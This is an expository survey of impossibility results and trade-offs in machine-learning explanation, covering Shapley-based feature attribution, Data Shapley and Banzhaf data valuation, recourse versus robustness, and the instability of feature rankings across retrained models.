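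Tsai and colleagues consider 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts 0.2 because they may not cooperate. A team of five earns 3, but all 11 together earn 0. The Shapley–Taylor index gives every person 0 because it scores people only by what they earn alone, and it gives every pair 0 because the pairs must share the remaining total, which is also 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to define the payoff. Faith-Shap is therefore better for predicting what smaller groups would earn, while Shapley–Taylor is better for keeping joint effects out of a feature's own score.

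### Valuing training data

Completeness has been questioned most in a different application, where the players are training examples. In Data Shapley, introduced in 2019, v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, such as its accuracy on validation data. An example's value is its Shapley value in this game. Developers use such values to find mislabelled data, choose training data and propose payments to the people who supplied it.

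*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) gives two reasons for dropping completeness here. The values need not add up to the model's accuracy, because accuracy is not money, and many applications use only the ranking of the examples. Game theorists use the term "semivalue" for a value that satisfies Shapley's other axioms. Each semivalue averages marginal contributions with weights that depend only on coalition size. Beta Shapley, for example, has two parameters that shift the weight towards small or large coalitions. Its developers dropped completeness to reduce variance, as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) explains.

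Suppose a model becomes accurate only when it has all three of its training examples, which is the same game as before. The weights in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) give the following values for Beta Shapley.

| Semivalue | Where the weight goes | Each example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Mostly to small coalitions | 1/15 | 1/5 |
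| Data Banzhaf | Equally to every coalition | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Data Shapley | Equally to every coalition size | 1/3 | 1 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | Mostly to large coalitions | 2/3 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | Only to the full set minus the example | 1 | 3 |

Wang and Jia chose equal weights because training a neural network involves chance, so the same data can give different accuracies. They valued 20 images, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for Data Banzhaf but only 0.038 for Data Shapley, whose rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next.

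They also proved that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of any semivalue. The safety margin is the smallest amount of noise that could reverse the ranking of two examples that the true scores clearly distinguish. By their formulas, with 20 examples, the Shapley value's margin is about 13 times that of leave-one-out, and the Banzhaf value's is 512 times. This advantage depends on measuring noise by its squared size summed over all coalitions. If noise is instead measured by the largest error in any coalition's score, every semivalue has the same safety margin, because the average gap between the two examples at each coalition size can shrink by at most twice that error. But the summed measure is more relevant for random training noise, since independent errors tend to cancel when the weights are even.

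More stable rankings were not always more useful. When Wang and Jia used the values to decide how often to train a network on each example, Data Banzhaf had the highest or joint-highest accuracy on 11 of 13 datasets, and led Data Shapley by at most 2.4 percentage points. In detecting mislabelled examples, it came first on only six datasets. Wang and Jia's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, average 0.33 for Data Banzhaf and 0.35 for Data Shapley over the 13 datasets, although they describe Data Banzhaf's overall performance as the best.

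### Choosing between unique answers

The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap are each the only method that satisfies a particular list of reasonable axioms, so uniqueness is not a reason to prefer one over the others. The theorems are more useful for showing which properties must be given up to get others. For instance, giving up completeness makes it possible to have scores that stay consistent when features are merged, but no method can have both properties along with linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

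Whether dropping an axiom is acceptable depends on the use. A company that only wants to discard its worst training data loses little without completeness. A company dividing a fixed sum among the people who supplied the data needs completeness, but it guarantees only that the payments add up to that sum. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) tests how much the individual payments depend on how v is defined. For example, a regression with 100 variables has no unique solution when it has fewer than 100 records, so someone must decide what value v gives such small coalitions. In one credit dataset, changing the size below which a coalition counts as untrained could move the median person's Data Shapley payment by about five times the average payment.

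By giving up completeness, Data Banzhaf can give small coalitions little weight, so its rankings were much more stable under this change. But they were about as unstable as Data Shapley's when Diehl and Wilson changed the measure of error or the relative cost of false positives. Across all their datasets and changes, between 2% and 5% of examples could move into or out of the bottom tenth.

More recently, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, selected training data by taking the examples with the highest values. On ordinary datasets without added errors, both Data Shapley and Data Banzhaf could do no better than random selection. They did better when some of the data was corrupted, because a bad example tends to be bad whichever other examples it is combined with. Among good examples, the highest-valued ones may be near-duplicates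 or all come from one class. No semivalue can show this, because it gives each example only a single number.

Tian and colleagues therefore valued each training example separately for each validation example. They then added training examples one at a time, giving less credit for helping with validation examples that the selected data already served well. This method beat random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every size they tested, and improved the results of Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley. Averaging the separate values would not have helped, because linearity makes the average equal to the original Data Shapley value. Changing the weights on coalitions would not change this, since every semivalue is linear.

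## Why complete and linear attributions can fail to answer questions about a model

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, which is one reason researchers recommend them. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that someone who sees only an attribution with these properties may do no better than guessing on some simple questions, such as whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction, or whether it would change the prediction at all.

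The theorem limits what people can learn from methods that satisfy two axioms, completeness and linearity. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both, although Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together.

### Deciding from the attribution alone

Bilodeau and colleagues start from tasks that people use attributions for. In recourse, an applicant wants to know whether a higher income would raise or lower her predicted risk of default. In a search for spurious features, a developer wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Both answers depend on what the model does when feature j lies within a task-dependent distance δ of xⱼ, its value in the explained input x.

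Each task becomes a hypothesis test. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant throughout this neighbourhood, and the alternative is that it varies significantly. The test takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its sensitivity, or true positive rate, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false. Its specificity, or 1 minus the false positive rate, is the probability of not rejecting it when it is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the relevant hypothesis, because the user does not know which of them is the real one.

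A perfect test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A biased coin that rejects 70% of the time, whatever the attribution, has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem says that for any complete and linear method, and any test that uses only its output,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In other words, the true positive rate cannot exceed the false positive rate, so no such test is guaranteed to beat a coin.

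### Two models with the same attribution

The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose a lender's model computes a risk score from income alone, on a scale where the applicant is at 0 and a better-paid baseline applicant is at 1. Model A's score rises with slope 1 until income reaches 0.2 and then falls steadily to −1. Model B's score falls with slope −1 throughout.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
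|---|---|---|
| 0 (the applicant) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 (the baseline) | −1 | −1 |

By completeness, the attribution to income must be f(0) − f(1), which is 1 for both models. The applicant would naturally conclude that her low income raises her risk and that earning a little more would reduce it. This is true of model B. Under model A, earning a little more increases her risk, which doesn't return to its original level until her income is a third of the way to the baseline.

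Any test for whether the score rises with income near 0 outputs "rises" with some probability p when the attribution is 1. Then p is both its true positive rate on model A and its false positive rate on model B. The worst-case true positive rate is therefore at most p and the worst-case false positive rate is at least p, which proves the theorem for one feature.

If model A ended at 3 instead of −1, the attribution would be −3 instead of 1, but the model would behave the same near the applicant. Any local behaviour can therefore go with any attribution. For the same reason, these attributions can't be relied on to find spurious features. A model that is flat up to 0.2 and then falls to −1 gives income an attribution of 1, although small changes in income have no effect. A model that rises to 0.2 and then falls back to 0 at the baseline gives income an attribution of 0, although small changes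 do have an effect.

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include piecewise linear functions such as A and B. ReLU networks satisfy this. Second, some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If the baseline income were 0.2, the attribution would be −0.2 for model A and +0.2 for model B, and a test could easily tell them apart.

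### From one feature to many

With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so the proof also needs linearity. It needs it only for additive models, which compute a separate function of each feature and add the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p)

The requirement is that feature j gets the same attribution from f as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. This is weaker than the usual linearity and dummy axioms combined, since those two imply it. The proof then has four steps:

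1. Add the same function of age, g, to model A and to model B.
2. By linearity, income gets the attribution it would get from A or B alone, and age gets the attribution it would get from g alone.
3. By completeness, income gets 1 in both cases, and age gets the same score in both cases.
4. The two lists of attributions are therefore identical, although a small rise in income has opposite effects in the two models.

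The same steps work for any number of features, and also when the baseline is a whole population. Feature j's attribution is then fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the population, and changing fⱼ for people outside the neighbourhood can move that average to any value.

A method that satisfied only completeness could avoid this failure. For example, it could give income a score equal to the model's slope at the applicant's income, and give age the rest of the total. The scores would add up to the right total, and the applicant could read the local effect of income from its score. But age could get a nonzero score even if the model ignored it.

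Giving up completeness does not necessarily help either. The Banzhaf value is not complete in general, but it equals the Shapley value on additive models, where each feature adds the same amount to every coalition. It therefore fails on models A and B too. Conditional SHAP can violate the linearity requirement when features are dependent, because it gives credit to features that the model ignores. But with a single feature it equals interventional SHAP, so it also fails on a pair of models like A and B.

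### Average cases and trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often attributions mislead, which depends on which models are likely. For example, let f(x) = ax + bx², and suppose the applicant has x = 1 and the population has mean 0 and variance 1. The prediction is a + b and the average prediction is b, so the attribution is a. The slope at x = 1 is a + 2b. If a and b are drawn independently from the same normal distribution with mean 0, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs 35% of the time. An applicant who used the attribution to decide whether to raise or lower x slightly would do better than by flipping a coin, but would still choose the wrong direction about a third of the time.

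In experiments, Bilodeau and colleagues also repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features of each network and compared the answers with what the network actually did. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line for random guessing, both for recourse on a wine-quality dataset and for spurious features on the image dataset CIFAR-10.

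The tests based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients sometimes had accuracy well above 50%, but they did not beat always guessing the more common answer. If a feature matters in 80% of cases, for example, someone who always answers "it matters" is right 80% of the time without looking at any attribution.

These results are more worrying for practice than the theorem, because nobody designed the networks to defeat an explanation method. They do not necessarily extend to the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which generally break completeness and so fall outside the theorem. For example, the gradient of model A at 0 correctly shows that the score rises at first, but it does not show the turn at 0.2.

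### Reading a near-zero value as no effect

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials as an example of the inference that their theorem undermines. Liu and colleagues built Trial Pathfinder, a program that uses health records to simulate completed lung-cancer trials under different eligibility criteria. As *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains, the program calculates Shapley values for the criteria. The value of a set of criteria is the hazard ratio for overall survival among patients who meet them. A hazard ratio below 1 means a lower death rate with the treatment than without it. Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that the criterion had no effect.

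An average of zero can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose a trial has two laboratory criteria, with these hypothetical results:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| First only | 0.75 |
| Second only | 0.75 |
| Both | 0.80 |

The first criterion lowers the hazard ratio by 0.05 when applied alone and raises it by 0.05 when added to the second, so its Shapley value is zero. The second criterion's value is also zero. Yet a trial that applied both could improve its hazard ratio by dropping either one. The theorem does not quite cover this case, because it concerns small changes to a feature and a criterion is either applied or not. But it is the same mistake in both cases to infer from a score of zero that there is no effect.

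The study's main practical result is safer than this reading of the Shapley values. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, relaxing the criteria doubled the number of patients who could have enrolled and reduced the hazard ratio by 0.05. *A conversation with James Zou* (Siranosian, 2022), an interview with one of the program's developers, describes software that analyses the hazard ratio for any group of patients defined by different criteria. So the team could use Shapley values to help choose criteria, then calculate directly what happened when it relaxed them.

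### Are the models contrived?

One might doubt that a real lender's model would bend at as convenient a place as Model A does. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) addresses this doubt by studying what a user can learn from an explanation when the model could be any in a whole class, such as all decision trees. The user starts with the models in the class that give the right prediction for the explained input, then rules out those that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this also rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs, so that the user knows more about those predictions than before.

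| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with limited slope | Functions with limited slope and limited curvature |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| Any input with a different decision | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a fixed depth |
| The nearest input with a different decision | – | Decision trees of any depth |

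The SHAP result holds because, apart from the average prediction, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with her. Suppose an auditor lists 1,000 other applicants, none of whom has exactly her income, age or loan amount. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate tiny box and give them any prediction without changing her SHAP values. The auditor therefore can't rule out any pattern of decisions about the other 1,000 from her SHAP values. A tree of depth three can't adjust its other predictions so freely, because it has at most eight different outputs.

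Even additive models have this problem. SHAP recovers exactly what each feature contributes to an additive model at the explained input. But if the function for income can be a tree of any depth, its value at $92,000 implies nothing about its value at $93,000. Günther and colleagues prove that, for such classes of models, any finite number of SHAP explanations of randomly chosen inputs is still uninformative.

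This only partly answers the objection that the models are contrived. The results cover familiar classes of models, but the proofs rely on unusual models in those classes, such as trees with a tiny box around each applicant. The definition also counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A user with good reason to think a trained model is fairly smooth may still learn something from an attribution, and Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future work. The experiments on trained networks are better evidence that the problem is common.

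The positive results show what a lender would have to add to an explanation. In the one-feature example, suppose the lender guarantees that the slope of the score never changes by more than β per unit of income. An attribution of 1 then implies that the slope at the applicant's income is between −1 − β/2 and −1 + β/2. If β is less than 2, the slope is negative, so the applicant can conclude that a small raise would reduce her score. No such guarantee holds for Model A, because its slope jumps from 1 to −1.5 at a single point. ReLU networks can have similar jumps in slope, so a lender that uses one may be unable to offer the guarantee.

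### Features that get zero for everyone

A developer may ask a broader question than the applicant's: whether the model uses a feature at all. To answer it, many scientists average each feature's absolute SHAP values over their data and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that discarding a feature can be unsafe even when its average is exactly zero.

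Suppose two features are always equal in the data, with half the people at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). A model returns 0 at (0, 0), 1 at (1, 1), 1 at (1, 0) and 2 at (0, 1). The first feature affects the output, raising it by 1 when the second feature is 0 and lowering it by 1 when the second is 1. But its interventional SHAP value is zero for every real person, because at both (0, 0) and (1, 1) it contributes 0.5 if it is added first and -0.5 if it is added second. The feature is arguably redundant here, since the second feature is enough to predict the output for real people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a stronger example, with data spread around a ring, in which the output varies with the first feature even among real inputs.

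Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. Shuffling breaks the link between the features, so all four combinations occur, and the first feature's average absolute value rises from 0 to 0.25. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that when the average over shuffled data is small, discarding the feature has little effect on the predictions. This holds for KernelSHAP's output even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly. A linear and complete method can therefore reliably answer one well-defined question, although many of the inputs it uses to do so never occur.

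### A question that attributions were not defined to answer

Defenders of SHAP can reply that the theorem shows it failing at a task it isn't meant for. An attribution compares the explained input with a baseline. Models A and B both score the applicant 1 higher than the baseline, so the attribution of 1 is correct. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanation algorithms compute statistics of functions "regardless of whether they are useful to an end user". On this view, an attribution isn't wrong because it doesn't reveal the local slope, just as an average isn't wrong because it doesn't reveal the spread.

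The mathematics supports this objection. With one feature, completeness fixes the score at the difference between the model's outputs at the explained input and at the baseline, so the score can't also give the slope at the explained input. But anyone who raises the objection concedes much of what Bilodeau and colleagues want to establish. The paper that introduced Integrated Gradients recommended the method for "accounting the contributions of each feature", and readers easily take a contribution to be something they could change. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor who reads a patient's SHAP values as a guide to what would happen if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The axioms do not support that reading, which is a claim about other inputs.

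Günther and colleagues do not conclude that attributions are useless. A developer looking for bugs can treat them as hints, because a false lead takes little effort to check. A misleading attribution could do more harm to an applicant who changes jobs because of it.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task first and then running the model on the inputs the task concerns. A user can distinguish models A and B by running each once at an income of 0.1, since one returns 0.1 and the other −0.1. The user cannot distinguish them from the attribution, even knowing that neither model's slope exceeds 1.5 in size.

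For spurious features, the procedure is to change feature j at random within the neighbourhood, run the model n times, and conclude that the feature matters if any output differs from the original prediction. A model that ignores the feature never produces a different output, so the specificity is 1. The sensitivity is at least

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the smallest share of the neighbourhood on which the output must differ if the feature matters. This share depends on how steep the model can be. Suppose the neighbourhood extends 0.2 in each direction, the slope never exceeds 1, and the developer wants to detect any change of at least 0.02. An output that is off by 0.02 at one point must already have been off over the preceding 0.02 of the feature's range, which is 5% of the neighbourhood. With q = 0.05, 45 runs give a sensitivity of 90%. That can be as cheap as calculating Integrated Gradients.

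Harder cases need many more runs. If the slope in this example could be as large as 100, q would fall to 0.0005, and a sensitivity of 90% would take about 4,600 runs. A small model for tabular data can do that many in seconds, but a large image model would take much longer. The number of runs also grows quickly when features have to change together. Trying every combination of ten values for five features takes 100,000 runs.

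Direct queries also assume that the model's output doesn't change too steeply, because otherwise they could miss a change between the inputs the developer tried. The developer still has to decide how large a neighbourhood to search, how small a change to ignore, and whether to hold the other features fixed while varying one. An applicant usually can't run the lender's model at all, so she has to rely on the lender to ask the question she cares about and report the answer.

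## Conflicts between faithfulness, robustness and stability

Users want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it correctly describes some aspect of the model. They also want it to be robust, so that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations, and stable, so that retraining the model on the same data doesn't change the explanation. Four theorems show that an explanation can't always have all the properties users want, but none of them determines which property to give up.

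### Advice that has to jump

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) study attributions that people use as advice, raising the features with positive scores and lowering those with negative ones. They assume that a person can change their input by at most a distance δ and wants to improve the outcome by at least τ. An attribution provides recourse if the person can achieve this by moving in its direction. This definition is lenient, because the size of the scores doesn't matter, any successful direction will do, and a person who cannot succeed may get any attribution. Robustness means that the attribution varies continuously with the input.

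Fokkema and colleagues prove that, for any δ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method both provides recourse and is robust. The theorem has three mild premises. The person seeking recourse must care only about the model's outputs before and after they change their input. Some change in output must satisfy them, and an unchanged output must not. The possible inputs must include a straight line longer than δ along which people can move.

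The model f(x) = x² shows why the properties conflict. Suppose a person can move x by at most 1 and needs to raise the output by at least 0.5.

1. Moving left by 1 changes the output by 1 − 2x, which is at least 0.5 if x is at most 0.25. Moving left therefore works for everyone up to 0.25.
2. By symmetry, moving right works for everyone from −0.25 upwards.
3. Below −0.25 only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. Above 0.25 it must be positive.
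4. A continuous attribution must therefore equal zero somewhere between −0.25 and 0.25. But a score of zero gives no direction, and everyone in that range has a way to succeed.

SmoothGrad gives this model an attribution of 2x, which is zero at x = 0 and so provides no recourse there. Counterfactual explanations, which report the nearest input that would get the desired outcome, always provide recourse when it exists, so for some models they must change abruptly between nearby inputs. For example, if a model rejects everyone inside a circle, the nearest way out is straight outwards, so two people just either side of the centre get opposite advice.

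Van Erven's failed attempts to submit an acceptable photo for a Dutch railway card inspired a more practical example. The team built a checker that accepts a photo if the squared difference between the average brightness of the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photo, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a zero score. SHAP gave all the pixels a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all a large positive one. None of these explanations helped, because making the whole photo lighter or darker does not change the contrast. Darkening only the background would have worked.

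The conflict disappears for some models. Suppose the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only accepted inputs. Then every rejected person has a single nearest accepted input, which changes continuously as the person's own input changes, so the counterfactual explanation is robust. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but adding a squared feature can break it. This fits an informal conjecture by Günther and colleagues that only models that are already simple can have useful local explanations for every input.

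A more demanding target can also remove the conflict, but this doesn't help anyone. If the output in the x² example must rise by 2, nobody who starts between −0.5 and 0.5 can succeed. The attribution can then pass through zero in that range, and 2x satisfies both requirements.

Fokkema and colleagues also suggest giving people a set of attributions instead of one. In the original example, people below −0.25 would get "left", those above 0.25 would get "right", and those in between would get both. An option can still appear or disappear abruptly, so this satisfies only a weaker form of robustness. But two people with nearly identical inputs would always share at least one option.

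If an explanation must give a single direction, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness. In this example, that does little harm to each person, because the attribution can jump at 0, where both directions work. Someone at 0.01 who is told to move right can still follow that advice after drifting to −0.01. The jump is a bigger problem for a lender that has to justify giving opposite advice to two almost identical applicants.

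### Local effects and totals

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove a conflict between two kinds of faithfulness, describing how the model responds near the explained input and accounting for the whole prediction. Their theorem concerns piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, whose inputs divide into regions. Within each region, the output is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, called the bias. To describe the local response, they require an attribution to depend only on the region's weights and bias, as the plain gradient does, so it is the same for every input in the region.

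Completeness conflicts with the requirement that scores stay constant within a linear region, because the prediction generally changes as the input moves through the region, and the sum of the scores must change with it. The conflict is easy to get around, because a reader who knows the gradient of a linear model can multiply it by the change in each feature and add the results to get the change in the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore replace completeness with a looser requirement. Someone who knows the explained input, the baseline and the attributions for both must be able to calculate the difference between the two predictions by some formula, not necessarily a sum.

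Their proof relies on the number of parameters. With D features, the linear function in each region has D weights and one bias, but an attribution has only D scores, so different linear functions must share the same scores. With one feature, for example, 2x + 1 and 2x + 5 both have a gradient of 2, so someone who knows only the gradient and that x = 3 can't tell whether the prediction is 7 or 11. Comparing the prediction with a baseline does not generally help, because the baseline may lie in another region with a different bias. The exceptions include linear models, which have only one region, and ReLU networks without biases. The proof also needs an unstated assumption that the scores vary continuously with the weights and bias. Otherwise, a method could encode the bias in the decimal digits of a score, though no practical method does this.

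Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, so its scores must vary within a region. Srinivas and Fleuret consider a model that returns x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Explained input | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

A small change to x₁ has three times the effect of the same change to x₂ at all three inputs, yet x₁ has the higher score at only one of them. No ReLU network can compute this model exactly, because the model's output jumps, but the network x₁ + 3x₂ + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1) behaves similarly. Its scores for x₁ and x₂ are 2.5 and 4 at (1.5, 1.5), and 10 and 9 at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret find such scores counter-intuitive. The scores are reasonable for someone who wants to compare the input with the baseline, since x₂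 has the larger effect on the first part of the path between them.

Their way out is to give up the restriction to one score per feature. For a ReLU network, the output is exactly

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the bⱼ are the biases inside the network. A full-gradient explanation reports each feature's gradient and each bias's term in the second sum. It stays constant within a region, and anyone who knows the input can calculate the prediction from it without a baseline. For the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, where the plain gradient gives only a zero, the full-gradient explanation gives 0 to the feature, 1 to the outer constant and 0 to the inner one.

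An applicant would learn little from hearing that her score came from a bias, a constant inside the network, and large networks have a great many of them. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine all the terms into a single picture called FullGrad. They acknowledge that this brings back the original conflict. When they blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest, the network's output changed least for FullGrad. Its use of absolute values helped in this test but hurt in another, which involved erasing the pixels that distinguish a handwritten 8 from a 3. Users who want a simple picture must therefore still decide which information to discard.

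### Where an approximation has to be accurate

The conflict between local effects and totals is part of a broader pattern that *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes for eight methods. Each method in effect fits a linear formula to the model's behaviour on altered copies of the explained input. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in whether they match the model's outputs or its gradients. The eight include methods introduced earlier, as well as C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features, and occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

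| Method | How it alters the input | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Adds noise | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Adds noise | Outputs |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies it by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies it by a number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME and KernelSHAP | Remove sets of features, with different weights | Outputs |
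| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Outputs |

Han and colleagues prove a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no explanation is accurate on every set of altered inputs unless the model is as simple as the explanation. Suppose the model is x² for x between −1 and 1. The straight line x − 0.25 fits it well near 0.5, but at −1 the line gives −1.25 and the model returns 1. Every straight line is wrong by at least 0.5 somewhere in this range, and the proof constructs a set of altered inputs that includes such a point. The theorem doesn't show that anyone would care about that set, so a method could still be best for all of a particular user's purposes.

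The experiments are more informative. Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 features and explained 100 of its predictions. They then changed the features each method ranked lowest, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. As in the earlier deletion tests, which methods did best depended on how the features were changed, because each method did well when the test altered inputs much as the method itself does.

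Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by a principle they call model recovery, which requires the explanation of a linear model to return the model's weights. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this test, while the other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three for continuous data, along with versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input that leave out the multiplication.

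This principle is another axiom, and it conflicts with completeness and the dummy axiom, which together require each feature's score to be its weight times its change from the baseline. An applicant who asks why her predicted risk is above average needs those scores. The weights would be more useful if she wants to know the effect of earning $1,000 more. Model recovery is therefore a reason to choose the weights only for people who have already decided they want them.

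### Retraining with correlated features

The three theorems above concern a single trained model. But lenders retrain their models, and training usually involves random choices, such as which rows of data each decision tree uses. The same data can therefore produce many models that are about equally accurate but rely on different features. Researchers call the set of all sufficiently accurate models the Rashomon set.

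*The Attribution Impossibility*, whose result for correlated features came up at the start, considers rankings of features by their overall importance, such as their average absolute SHAP value. It defines three properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first feature greater importance.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
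- It is decisive if it places one feature above the other in every pair. The paper calls this "complete", but it has nothing to do with scores summing to the prediction.

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and decisive if training can produce two models that rank a pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose income matters more than the applicant's debt-to-income ratio in one model and less in another. A decisive ranking must place one feature first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the second model. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place the debt-to-income ratio first.

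Correlation makes such pairs of models likely, because a model can get the information that two features share from either one. But correlation alone is not enough. In a breast cancer dataset, the features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and swapped places 48% of the time across 50 models. Two other features had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and swapped only 2% of the time. The paper also found no unstable pairs in what appear to be the loan records that Pratama and Tseng used, where age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 but age was about three times as important.

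The paper reports how common the problem is across 77 public datasets, using 20 boosted-tree models (sums of many small decision trees) trained on each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one correlated pair appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models often fails to reveal a slightly unstable pair. But the more pairs a dataset has, the more likely it is that at least one crosses the threshold by chance. By the paper's figures, a pair whose true rate is only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing it. With 20 such pairs, the chance that at least one crosses would be about 79% if they were independent. The survey shows that some instability is common, but not that most rankings in those datasets are unreliable.

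Instability could still matter a lot to applicants. In a simulation with five correlated income features, including salary and bonus, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

### What the computer check covers

The proof checker Lean has verified the core theorem, which assumes only that training can produce models that rank the two features in opposite orders. Lean also checked many of the paper's numerical results, but those rest on further assumptions about how training works, which a proof checker cannot test against real models.

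The main numerical result concerns how unevenly boosted trees divide importance between two equally useful features with correlation ρ. The argument assumes that the feature used in the first split absorbs all the information the two share. Only a fraction 1 − ρ² of the other feature's variance is then new, so later trees split on it only 1 − ρ² times as often. If importance is also proportional to the number of splits, the first feature appears more important by a factor of

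1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula gives 1.33 when ρ = 0.5 and about 5.3 when ρ = 0.9. In the paper's experiments with ρ = 0.9, the ratio of splits ranged only from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on the depth of the trees. For the deepest trees, the ratio was 2.23 even when ρ = 0.3, where the formula gives 1.10, so correlation can't be the main cause of the imbalance there. The paper describes the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction and offers a corrected version that fits trees with a single split much better. These discrepancies don't affect the core theorem, because it doesn't depend on the size of the imbalance.

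The paper also wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

### Averaging models or keeping what they agree on

The paper proposes training at least 25 models, averaging each feature's importance across them, and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. The ranking is then no longer decisive about the tied features. In simulated data with ρ = 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 18.7% to 3.7%.

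The number of models needed depends on the pair of features. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average importance and σ the standard deviation of that difference across models. To keep the chance of getting the order wrong to 5%, a user needs to average about 2.71 × (σ/Δ)² models. That is 11 models if Δ is half of σ, but about 120 for worst perimeter and worst area, where Δ is about 0.15σ. With 25 models, that pair still swapped places 29.8% of the time. The paper reports a rate of zero with 50 models, probably because the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 used the same ones.

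Averaging can also hide disagreement between good models. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two correlated features, x₁ and x₂, played identical roles. They then explained a prediction for which both features had the same value. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and so did the average, which scored x₂ at 4.65 and x₁ at 3.90. But the fifth network disagreed, and it was the second most accurate. The true relationship gave no reason to rank either feature higher.

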